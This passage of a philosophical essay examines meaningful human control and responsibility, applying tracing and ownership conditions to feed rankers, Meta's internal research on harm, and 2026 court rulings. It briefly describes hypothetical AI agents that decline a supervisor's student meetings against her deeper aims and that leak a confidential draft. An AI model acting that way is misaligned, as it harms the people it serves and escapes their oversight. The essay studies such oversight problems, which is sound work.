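If all the test photographs are like the first two, the classifier will score 100% even though it tracks snow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require a system to get every possible case right, and they allow that probabilistic systems can track reasons. Somebody therefore has to decide how reliable a system must be for its purpose.

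A feed ranker can have the same fault. Suppose the executives want to show posts that people are glad to have seen, and use comments as a sign of this. Comments on a cousin's holiday photograph probably mean that people are glad, but comments on the argumentative election post may mean that they are furious. Both raise the post's score, so the ranker tracks comments rather than gladness.

The other half of tracking concerns human reasons. If the executives came to care about quarrels, the formula wouldn't change by itself, but an engineer could lower w2 in response. The firm and the software together can therefore track a reason that the software alone cannot. But if the executives change their minds in January and the weight stays at 5 until June, the feed fails to track their reasons for those five months.

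The software doesn't have to understand any of this. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), which applies tracking to creative work with generative AI, requires only functional responsiveness. When a creator revises a judgement or objects to an output, later outputs should change in a reasonably stable and useful way. The paper acknowledges that this is a standard for judging control and not yet a way to measure it.

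### Whose reasons, and how far off

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human. They may be those of a designer, a programmer or a legislator, and need not be the user's. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic law even if its passenger is in a hurry. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the account to scientific research. It stresses that many people build and run such systems, and that control requires the two conditions to hold for some of them.

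*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* instead describes tracking as following the justified reasons or expectations of the people a system affects. For a feed, this could reverse the conclusion. A user may want to see her sister's news and be asleep by eleven, while the executives want her to stay until midnight. A ranker that keeps her up tracks the executives' reasons well and hers badly, so whether the feed is under human control depends on which humans we mean.

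Even one person has different kinds of reasons, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange by their distance from the action. Near ("proximal") reasons are close to the action in time and narrow in content, such as a driver's intention to brake now. Distant ("distal") reasons are broader plans, values and norms, such as her plan to get home safely. A car can respond well to every near reason to slow down, merge or give way and still drive in a way that doesn't fit her plan.

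In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They imagine an agent that handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. Over a week it declines a number of meetings, each for a good local reason, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them. The woman cares a great deal about supervising her students and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but she would find nothing wrong if she checked any single refusal.

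Feed rankers have the same weakness on a larger scale. A ranker may correctly predict every time that a user is likely to comment on a post, and still leave her, after a year of such posts, with an impression of her neighbours that neither she nor the executives wanted her to have. Reviewing one ranking at a time would not reveal this effect.

Baum and colleagues suggest that the person in charge write down her distant reasons before the agent starts, along with the limits of its authority and the conditions under which it must hand a case back. She then inspects what it did and revises the instructions. This is sensible, but it includes only the reasons she manages to put into words, and Baum and colleagues accept that she will discover some of her reasons only by seeing the agent go wrong.

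### Reasons that move people and reasons that count

Suppose a minister orders an automated system to recover benefits from a group of claimants because she mistakenly believes they were overpaid. Her belief, together with her wish to recover the money, is her *motivating* reason, the reason she acts on. A *normative* reason is a consideration that actually counts in favour of an act, whether or not it motivates anyone. Because the claimants owe nothing, the minister has a motivating reason to pursue them but no normative one. Near and distant reasons can each be of either kind.

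The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that the system should track normative reasons, and Baum and colleagues agree. The theory of guidance control also supports this view. An addict who can't stop has plenty of motives but can't respond to the good reason to stop. Likewise, a benefits system that faithfully carries out the minister's mistake responds to the minister but not to the facts that ought to guide it.

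Veluwenkamp also sees a problem with this answer, because on some moral theories, including many forms of consequentialism, a normative reason for one person is a reason for everybody. If preventing hardship is a reason for the minister, it is equally a reason for the programmer and the caseworker. A system that tracks this reason is not tracking any one person's reasons in particular, so we cannot use tracking to determine who is responsible for what the system does.

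Baum and colleagues reply that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. The supervisor in their example has a reason to make time for her students that a stranger does not have in the same way. They concede that the reply covers only cases where somebody occupies such a role. It suits a professor and her assistant better than a platform. An executive's role there gives her reasons to raise revenue as well as to protect users, and the firm may employ nobody whose job is to look after users' interests. It may be better to use tracking to decide whether a system responds to the right reasons, and to decide on other grounds who must answer for it.

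### A system that serves bad aims

Suppose a firm wants quarrels because angry people stay longer and see more adverts. When the executives want more quarrels, the engineers raise w2 and more quarrels appear. This ranker seems to track human reasons very well. If it counts as under meaningful human control, is something wrong with the account?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never meant control to guarantee good behaviour. They describe a commander who knows that her autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon responds to her reasons and to the features of the battlefield she cares about, so they count it as tracking. This must be the right verdict on control, because otherwise the commander could defend herself by saying that the weapon was out of control, even though it did exactly what she wanted.

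But the verdict is hard to reconcile with the view that a system must track normative reasons. The commander has no good reason for her attack, and the executives have none for the quarrels. If only normative reasons count, neither system meets the tracking condition, and the operators with the worst aims have the least control.

Strong responsiveness led to the same problem, since it would have excused ordinary wrongdoers for ignoring good reasons. The moderate version avoids this, and we can apply a similar test here by asking whether the people in the mechanism can recognise the reasons against what they are doing, and whether the software would behave differently if they acted on those reasons. The executives who want quarrels know why users might object, and they could lower the weight to 1 within days. They therefore have guidance control of the ranking, even though they are using it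 badly.

### The thermostat and the tie

Wood (2026) argues that tracking is too demanding a requirement for control, even when everybody means well. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72°F, and it keeps the room at that temperature. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is cold, which gives Wood a moral reason to turn up the heat. The thermostat can't detect this reason. Wood then imagines a more advanced thermostat that senses how warm he himself feels. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so it cools the room. It has failed to track his moral reasons, but he maintains that it is under his control and that he has simply forgotten about his colleague.

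Wood is right about the device, but his example is weaker against the idea that the person and the device together must be responsive. He could have remembered the meeting and changed the setting, and the room would then have been warmer. Even if he could change it only early in the morning, as he supposes in one version, he and the device together were responsive at that point. His criticism is stronger where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracking to weapons by themselves and object that weapons can't follow the reasoning that international law requires. Wood points out that the law requires this reasoning of the people who use weapons, not of the weapons.

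He also assumes that people retain ultimate control over the program, which he says excludes systems that keep learning while in use. A benefits system with fixed rules may resemble his thermostat, but a ranker that retrains on its users' behaviour can drift away from what its operators intended when they set it up, so their responsiveness to reasons at launch is not enough.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a different problem, which is that reasons do not always single out one best act. On his reading, a system that tracks reasons must identify the relevant ones, weigh them, and act on the result rather than decide arbitrarily. This leaves open what the system should do when the weighing does not favor one act over the others.

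For example, the executives may have sound reasons to count a comment for more than a like, but not for too much more. Those reasons are unlikely to determine an exact weight. Suppose any comment weight, w2, from 2 to 3 is consistent with them. In the invented feed, the holiday photograph scores 0.40 + 0.02 × w2 and the election post scores 0.25 + 0.08 × w2, so they tie when w2 is 2.5. The photograph ranks first when w2 is 2, by 0.44 to 0.41, and the election post ranks first when w2 is 3, by 0.49 to 0.46.

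The executives' reasons therefore don't determine what the user sees. An engineer has to pick a number, which the software applies to everybody. The firm may still be in control, just as a person who picks one of two equally good routes home is still driving the car. But the two conditionals can't establish whether 2 or 3 was the right response, because either would be acceptable. The election post came first because the firm picked one weight from the range its reasons supported, with no further reason for that weight.

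## What platforms did when their own research showed harm

In the invented example, the launch procedure that kept the comment weight at 5 responded only to reasons about time spent. Meta, called Facebook until October 2021, has faced real decisions of the same kind. Outsiders learned about them from thousands of pages of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to American regulators and Congress in 2021, and from later lawsuits.

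### Four steps from evidence to change

A firm that responds to evidence of harm gets through four steps:

1. Somebody in the firm finds evidence of the harm.
2. People with the authority to act recognise it as a reason to change something.
3. They have a remedy, meaning a change that would reduce the harm and that they are able to make.
4. They make the change, and the system behaves differently.

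If a firm has no evidence of harm, it may simply be ignorant, though it may also have avoided looking. If it has evidence but nobody in authority sees why it matters, the firm lacks receptivity. If there is no remedy, it lacks regulative control over the outcome. The hard case is a firm that has the evidence, sees why it matters and has a remedy, but does nothing.

A driver who sees a child in the road and doesn't brake may have faulty brakes, or he may not care enough to stop. If he braked sharply for a pothole a minute earlier, the brakes work. Similarly, if a platform's executives promptly change the ranker when users comment less, but not when research shows that it harms people, they can't easily claim that they were unable to change it.

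### Meaningful social interactions

Through 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less and less. In November the team behind the News Feed, Facebook's main feed, settled on a new goal called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and built the first version in little more than a month. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the leaked documents, describes how staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and combined the answers with experiments and their own judgement. They arrived at this scale for the first half of 2018:

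| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained roughly five different words. The company could multiply its points according to how close the two people were, such as by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was worth 9 points, nine times the base value of a like.

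Suppose the cousin's holiday photograph gets 60 likes and 2 long comments, while the election post gets 10 likes, 12 angry reactions and 8 long comments. Ignoring closeness, the photograph scores 60 + 60 = 120 points and the election post scores 10 + 60 + 240 = 310. This can happen even if nobody prefers quarrels, because people write more when they disagree and the scale weights long comments heavily.

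Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said publicly that the change would improve users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. Inside the company, staff also worried that people might eventually stop using it. Both motives could be genuine. It is unclear whether people did spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, that time on the platform fell as predicted, but Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at the feed among the things that rose.

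### The warnings

In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users, many of whom felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make more of them. He had a commercial interest, but Facebook's own research supported his complaint. In November, one of its researchers found that negative comments on posts linking to BuzzFeed brought more clicks, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and sites.

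In April 2019, two researchers reported what European political parties had told Facebook. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. This is an example of the outer stage of Fischer and Ravizza's account, because posters had noticed what the formula rewarded and were producing more of it. The parties had a motive to blame Facebook for their own conduct, so the estimate is weak evidence of the size of the effect, but it was a strong reason to investigate.

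The remedies came from Facebook's integrity team, which worked to improve the quality of what people saw. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts shown to people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Later the team focused on "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share. In early tests, reducing this boost for posts about civic matters and health also reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. It had also begun making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

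Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed to Zuckerberg that the company extend the change to other kinds of content. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely a user was to comment on or share political content.

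By April 2020, the evidence had reached the top of the company, and Zuckerberg had been presented with a remedy that had worked for two kinds of post. It might not have worked as well for other posts, so it was reasonable to test it first. But his condition was about engagement, and would have blocked the change even if the tests had shown that it helped users.

### When engagement fell

In April 2018, three months after the launch, the company found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day. The company responded by relying less on MSI there and recommending more video. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of the two.

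| Problem | When staff raised it | What Facebook did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer comments, likes and reshares | New goal set in November 2017 | Launched MSI in January 2018 | About 2 months |
| Fewer daily Android users in India | April 2018 | Less MSI and more video in 11 countries by the end of September | About 5 months |
| Outrage attracting clicks and comments | Memo of November 2018 | Reduced the downstream boost for civic and health posts in spring 2020 | About a year and a half |
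| Reactions favouring controversial posts | Late 2017 | Cut the angry reaction to zero around October 2020 | Nearly 3 years |

The response times are not all measured from the same starting point. Comments had been falling for most of 2017 before anyone set a new goal, so the first figure makes the company look faster than it was. Harm is also harder to measure than use, because software can count daily users in India, but someone has to decide what counts as outrage and how much is too much.

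Even with these allowances, the Indian case is a good comparison. Both cases involved the same ranker and the same measure, MSI, and in both the remedy was to give MSI less weight. When the company was losing users, it made that change within months, country by country, so it was able to reduce MSI's weight.

### The price of an angry face

The last row of the table has the clearest record because it concerns a single number. Facebook counted each of the five emoji reactions it had added to the like button (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) as five likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021) first reported this in the Washington Post, in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the headline, since love earned five points too. The objection is sound about the original choice, because a firm that gives love and anger the same weight has not set out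 to promote anger.

In late 2017, before the launch, an employee asked on an internal message board whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable posts, according to an account published by the Brazilian outlet Canal Meio. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, Facebook found in 2018 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic political material or anti-vaccine content.

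In 2019 staff proposed reducing the value of the reactions, but Facebook dropped the idea at the last moment. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* quotes an employee who attributed this to caution about treating different emotions differently. That caution had some basis, since another employee pointed out that December that people in Myanmar take a "haha" on a serious post as an insult, so no single ranking of the emojis would suit every country. But Facebook could have avoided this problem by lowering the value of all five reactions equally.

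In 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry reaction, first to 1.5 points and then, around 1 October, to zero. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that the company's data scientists found users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. The feared trade-off therefore did not exist. Nobody could have been sure of this in 2017, but Facebook routinely tests ranking changes on a fraction of its users, and such a test could have settled the question much sooner.

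The change also had a limited effect. With angry reactions worth zero points, the election post in the example drops from 310 points to 250 but still outscores the photograph, which has 120, because most of the post's points come from comments.

The July 2020 proposal makes it harder to tell why the company acted. It records that staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. A company that lowers a weight only to avoid embarrassment resembles the benefits agency that responded to its legal exposure and not to its claimants. But both numbers were low, and concern about harm may already have persuaded the ranking team to go that low.

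### Teenagers and Instagram

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 on Instagram's internal research into teenagers. In one set of slides, 32% of the girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made this worse. Meta replied that on 11 of the 12 problems in the same study, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. The reply matters for judging the app overall, but body image was the exception, so the reply doesn't justify ignoring that finding. The evidence is limited because teenagers can report how they feel without knowing what caused it.

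Instagram considered hiding the number of likes on each post as a remedy. It found no improvement in well-being when it tested this, but in 2021 it still gave users the option to hide the counts. The fourth step requires a change that affects the harm, and Instagram's own evidence suggested that this one would not.

In 2020, researchers at Meta and the survey firm Nielsen came closer to testing causes by studying what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. The plaintiffs, who include American school districts, allege that Meta then stopped the research and blamed the results on negative press coverage of the company, while some of its staff insisted that the results were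 valid. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

The methodological worry is valid, because people know when they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it causes misery may report feeling better for that reason alone. But the natural response to such a flaw was a better study, perhaps one that measured sleep or school attendance as well as mood. By stopping the research, the firm kept further evidence from its executives. A decision process can respond to every reason it receives and still be bad if the people who run it also choose which reasons it receives.

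In the same filings, the plaintiffs say that researchers at Meta recommended in 2019 making all teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, so that adult strangers could not easily contact them. The company asked its growth team to study the effect, and in 2020 the team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. In 2021 Instagram made new accounts private by default for users under 16 but left existing public accounts as they were. The company made private accounts the default for teenagers generally in 2024, when it launched Teen Accounts.

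A privacy default is easy to understand and its effects are easy to predict, unlike those of a change to the ranking formula. Somebody had estimated how many users the remedy would lose, and the partial change of 2021 shows that the software could support it. If the plaintiffs' account is accurate, the five-year delay between the recommendation and the general default was mostly due to Meta's priorities. Meta disputes the account and says the plaintiffs have taken quotations out of context.

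TikTok's internal documents show a similar gap between launching a remedy and changing behaviour. In 2024, NPR and Kentucky Public Radio read passages of a Kentucky lawsuit that officials had failed to redact properly. TikTok had introduced a tool that showed teenagers a prompt, which they could dismiss, after 60 minutes of use in a day. In the company's own test, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4%. The documents also listed public trust, through media coverage, as one measure of the tool's success. TikTok said that the lawsuit relied on misleading quotations and outdated documents, and pointed to its voluntary safety features. But the tool was one of those features, and selective quotation does not easily explain such a small drop in use.

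### What the courts have decided

Several of these disputes reached trial in 2026.

| Case | Result | Sum | Position at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, first trial (jury, March) | Meta and YouTube negligent | $6 million | Meta has appealed; Google, which owns YouTube, said it would |
| New Mexico, first phase (jury, March) | Meta broke consumer protection law | $375 million | Meta said it would appeal |
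| New Mexico, second phase (judge, August) | Meta created a public nuisance | $567 million | Meta said it would appeal |
| Oakland, state attorneys general (August) | Settlement during the trial | About $17–18 billion | The judge approved it |
| Los Angeles, second trial (October) | Meta settled with both plaintiffs | Not reported | Snap is the only defendant left |

The first Los Angeles case concerned a woman of 20, known as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback because Section 230, a federal law from 1996, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In June,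 Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied a new trial, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley regardless of the content, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. Meta filed its notice of appeal in July. It maintains that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

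The New Mexico jury instead considered whether statements by Zuckerberg and other executives had misled the public, and worked through a checklist of what Meta had allegedly known and not disclosed. Lee's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* reports that the checklist included the amount of content about teenage suicide, the difficulty of keeping out children under 13, and the role of algorithms in promoting sensational or harmful material. The state relied on internal documents, former employees and experts. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*.

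For the four-step test, the New Mexico verdict bears mainly on what Meta knew, because a company can deceive the public about a harm it cannot prevent. The Los Angeles verdict also bears on what the companies could have done, since a negligent design is one that the company could and should have made safer. Neither jury ruled on whether Meta's executives had weighed the reasons properly. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that one Los Angeles juror said she and the others had wanted the companies "to feel it". Appeals courts could still overturn both verdicts.

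In the second phase of the New Mexico case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to limit teenagers' monthly use and restrict notifications, among other measures, under a five-year decree. He compared the platforms' effects to pollution drifting out of a factory (Hay, Knauth and Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026). But he held that Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech prevented him from ordering changes to the algorithm, endless scrolling or automatic playback (Source NM, *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*, 2026), so Meta kept control of the ranker.

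The two New Mexico sums come to $942 million. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) sets this against a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, which makes it less than six days' earnings. (A further $25 billion penalty, which another New Mexico judge ordered in October, comes from a separate case about data privacy.)

The Oakland settlement was much larger. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, who had worked on child safety at Meta, testified that internal studies found young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted. It also reports that the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature they said he had praised in public although few teenagers used it. Meta settled in the second week of the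 trial without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and to block them from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction.

Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion, but the company will pay some $5.3 billion of that only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. Meta argues that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. The 2020 experiment gives this some support, since Instagram users whom researchers moved to a chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, although those users were adults. The argument may explain why a shared standard would work better, but not why Meta couldn't have set its own limits earlier. It has now agreed to set them even if its rivals refuse.

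An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies with the settlement. But Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, outsiders may have to wait for another leak or lawsuit to learn how Meta responds the next time its own research shows harm.

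### Selected documents and competing reasons

Facebook first responded to the leaks by saying that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" could not support fair conclusions about the company. Ortutay (2021), in *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users*, also reports the company's denial that it put engagement above safety and its figures of $13 billion and 40,000 people devoted to keeping users safe.

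The reply weakens a general claim, such as that Meta usually ignores evidence of harm. Supporting that claim would require knowing how often the company quietly fixed problems its researchers found, and a whistleblower has little reason to copy records of those successes. The collection does include some of them. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists launches and experiments intended to reduce inflammatory content in countries at risk of violence, to weaken the effect of angry reactions, and to stop bullying comments from counting as meaningful interactions.

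The selection of documents matters much less for a particular decision. If Stepanov's April 2020 memo is genuine and complete, other documents would not change the condition that Zuckerberg set. They might explain why he set it, for instance by showing that he doubted the tests, so the inference about his reasons should stay tentative.

The company also had other reasons, some of them good. Friends' comments matter to people, and a formula that ignored them would have demoted holiday photographs as well as quarrels. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of ranking, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that the integrity team was there to deal with this. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that political divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook. Stone's point limits how much of the harm one can blame on the ranking change. Backstrom's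 raises the question of how the people who could approve the integrity team's remedies responded to them.

### No control, or control for other ends

A firm that recognises a reason and does not act on it may have lost control, like an agoraphobic who knows that he should go out but can't, or it may be in control and want something else more.

Some of the evidence fits the first reading. Ortutay quotes an employee who described colleagues as angry and powerless, and Facebook's own teams never worked out why engagement had fallen in 2017. But Zuckerberg made the decisions about launches, and most of the employees who felt powerless did not. He holds the majority of the voting shares and controls the board, and no one was in place to overrule him.

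His condition for launching the wider change also fits the second reading better. He seems to have thought that reducing false and divisive content was a reason to act, but not a sufficient one if it meant a material loss of engagement. If so, he weighed two considerations and preferred one, which is not a loss of self-control even if he weighed them badly.

Fischer and Ravizza's moderate standard supports this verdict. Facebook's decisions on health posts, civic posts and countries at risk of violence show an understandable pattern of recognising reasons, some of them moral, and the company acted in each case, which is enough for guidance control of the ranking.

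Watson objected that reacting to an extreme incentive proves little about reacting to ordinary ones, and a lawsuit that costs up to $18 billion to settle is about as extreme an incentive as a company faces. The objection would be serious if the settlement were the only time Meta had acted on evidence of harm, but in 2020 Meta cut the downstream boost and the angry reaction without a court order. A stricter standard that required reactions to a fair range of reasons would be harder for Meta to meet, because it acted most readily when it would lose little engagement or when outside pressure was strong. But that pattern reflects a launch criterion that its executives chose and could have changed, so failing the stricter standard would not excuse them.

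A company can control a system for other ends without wanting the harm it causes. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) claims that design which captures young people's attention is the business model "working as intended". That may be right about attention, which Meta sells to advertisers, but it would be too strong a claim about outrage, which staff described as a side effect and a liability, and which the company tried to reduce when it could do so without giving up much. The documents fit better with executives who accepted the quarrels in order to get more comments.

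This verdict applies to the decisions to keep the weights, but not necessarily to the decision to introduce them. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told the Journal that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the 2018 change might backfire. When the change launched, the executives had many reassuring surveys and one employee's question about emojis. By April 2020, they had the memos, complaints from political parties and a remedy that had passed its early tests. They no longer needed to predict the formula's effect because their own researchers had measured it.

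## What an operator must understand to own a system's behaviour

By April 2020 Facebook's executives knew much about what their ranking formula did to people's feeds, although they could not have explained how its learned models produced any particular probability. Guidance control requires the process behind a decision to be the agent's own and responsive to reasons. Someone who runs a system she can't fully explain may wonder whether its behaviour is hers in this sense.

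### Making a mechanism one's own

Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition excludes cases such as brainwashing, in which a person's deliberation may respond to reasons but is somebody else's handiwork. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise it, an agent takes responsibility for a mechanism, and so makes it her own, when three things are true:

1. She sees that her decisions have effects in the world.
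2. She sees that other people may have moral reactions towards her because of those effects.
3. She holds both views because her evidence supports them.

To own a system's behaviour, an operator must hold certain beliefs about herself, so a chief executive who announces after a scandal that she takes full responsibility may still not meet the conditions.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She can't predict how the coin will land, but she knows that the procedure is random and has decided to rely on it, so she can't blame the coin for the result. Ownership therefore requires her to know what kind of procedure she is using, but doesn't require her to predict its result.

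Suppose someone tosses a coin to make a decision, not knowing that a friend has swapped it for one with two heads. She is wrong about the procedure, and it is less clear that the result is hers than it would be with a fair coin. A benefits manager is in a similar position if he buys fraud-detection software believing that it assesses cases carefully, when it does little better than chance. However, he could have asked for the test results, whereas she had no such option.

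### From one driver to many people

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be too drunk to control the car, but he is still responsible, because he was sober when he chose to drink and knew that he would be driving. Philosophers say that his responsibility *traces* back to that choice. If someone had slipped a drug into his tea instead, there would be no such choice to trace it to.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to machines and to several people at once. They discuss an airliner whose collision-avoidance system can swerve away from another aircraft faster than a pilot could. Pilots normally defer to the system in an emergency but can override it, for instance when the pilot of the other plane has obviously overridden his own system. Before he flies, the pilot should check that the system will let him do what he ought to do, or have somebody check for him. If he skips the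 check and the system later prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the skipped check.

But no pilot can inspect everything. He relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if one of them fails him, responsibility may trace to that person instead. Designers also owe him a system he can check without undue difficulty. By the same reasoning, the engineers who build a feed ranker owe the executive who approves it a test report she can understand.

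Their tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and how it may affect the world, and that others may legitimately hold this person to account for it. In their example, programmers know the limits of a weapon but assume that the commanders will answer for it, while the commanders accept that they must answer for it but overestimate what it can do. The two groups together have the necessary knowledge, but the condition is not met because no single person has all of it.

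The phrase "in a position to understand" covers even an executive who had the test report on her desk and never opened it. This is useful for assigning blame, because she can't escape it by not reading the report. It is less useful for preventing harm, since a system that nobody understood could still meet the condition.

### How it works, what it does and where it fails

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, restate the condition as "proper moral and technical understanding" by at least one person. They say that somebody who doesn't know that mercury expands would lack this understanding of a thermometer. That seems too strict. A nurse who knows nothing about mercury may still know that the reading rises with a fever and is unreliable just after a cup of hot tea. That nurse is less likely to misdiagnose the patient than a physicist who understands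 expansion but has forgotten about the tea.

The example separates three things that one might understand about a system:

- **How it computes:** the steps that lead from its input to its output.
- **What it tends to do:** the outputs it usually gives for various kinds of input.
- **Where it fails:** the conditions in which those outputs go wrong.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention capabilities and possible effects, so their wording mainly requires knowledge of a system's tendencies and failures. Knowing how the system computes is valuable because it often reveals the failures, but there are other ways to find them.

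An engineer of a learned model can read the code, inspect every number in the model and rerun the calculation for any post. But she usually can't say why those numbers give a particular post a probability of 0.08 and not 0.03. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that such a process can be difficult even for its programmer to explain and predict.

An operator can learn a ranker's tendencies by measuring them. If the ranker gives each of 1,000 posts a 0.08 probability of getting a comment from the user, about 80 should get one. Suppose exactly 80 do, but when she splits the posts by language, she finds comments on 60 of the 500 posts in one language (12%) and 20 of the 500 in the other (4%). The ranker's 8% prediction matches the overall rate but is too low for the first language and too high for the second.

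She found this failure because she thought to split the posts by language. Faults that depend on something she never thought to check will stay hidden, as the classifier's reliance on snow would have if nobody had tested it on a photo of a husky in snow. Her list of known failures will also go out of date as the model retrains and users change their habits.

So an engineer can know a learned model's tendencies well and its failures partly, without understanding much about how it reaches a given output. That is enough for her to own its behaviour if she also knows which conditions she has not tested. If she then launches the model in a country whose languages she never tested, she knows she is relying on something unchecked, much as the coin-tosser does, except that other people bear the result.

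### What the earlier choice could foresee

Tracing works for the drunk driver because anyone can foresee that drinking before driving may lead to a crash. The philosopher Manuel Vargas objects, in "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005), that people often can't foresee the later harm when they make the earlier choice. In one of his examples, a teenager named Jeff decides to become more of a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular with girls. He succeeds, and the habit sticks. Years later, as a manager, he has to lay people off, and he does it callously without noticing. We want to blame him for this, but as a teenager he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs.

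Vargas thinks such cases are common, because people form much of their character before they can see where it will lead. If responsibility requires foresight, tracing will often not lead back to an earlier moment when the person had it. Operators seem to be in a worse position than Jeff. When Facebook decided in 2017 how many points to give comments and reshares, nobody could have been expected to foresee that a Polish political party would report making most of its posts negative.

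John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply in "The Truth about Tracing" (2009) that Vargas describes the outcome too specifically. Young Jeff could not foresee those particular layoffs, but he could foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly at some point. Similarly, Facebook could have foreseen that people who post for a living would post whatever the formula rewarded, and an employee asked before the launch whether the weights would favour controversy.

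The reply is convincing up to a point, but anything is foreseeable if described in general enough terms. Every engineer knows that *something* may go wrong. To support responsibility, the description should be specific enough to suggest a precaution. "Posters will exploit whatever we reward" is specific enough because it suggests watching what posters do after the launch, whereas "There may be problems" suggests no particular precaution.

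Another reply is that we don't need to trace Jeff's responsibility to an earlier choice. If the adult Jeff can still recognise that his staff deserve some kindness, his deliberation responds to reasons, and he is responsible for what he does now. This reply is more useful for operators, because a running system keeps giving them new chances to decide. Once reports of harm arrive, operators who keep the system on are choosing to do so with that evidence available. The reply doesn't establish their responsibility for harm that happens before any evidence arrives.

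### Answering without fault

Baum and colleagues (2026) propose a form of responsibility for such harm that applies to a person who sets an AI agent's terms in advance and then lets it work, like the research leader whose assistant handled her correspondence. Suppose she wrote sensible instructions, reviewed the results and revised the instructions when she should have, but the agent still exposed a confidential draft through an interaction that her earlier reviews gave her no reason to expect. Baum and colleagues hold that she is *answerable* for this even though she did nothing wrong.

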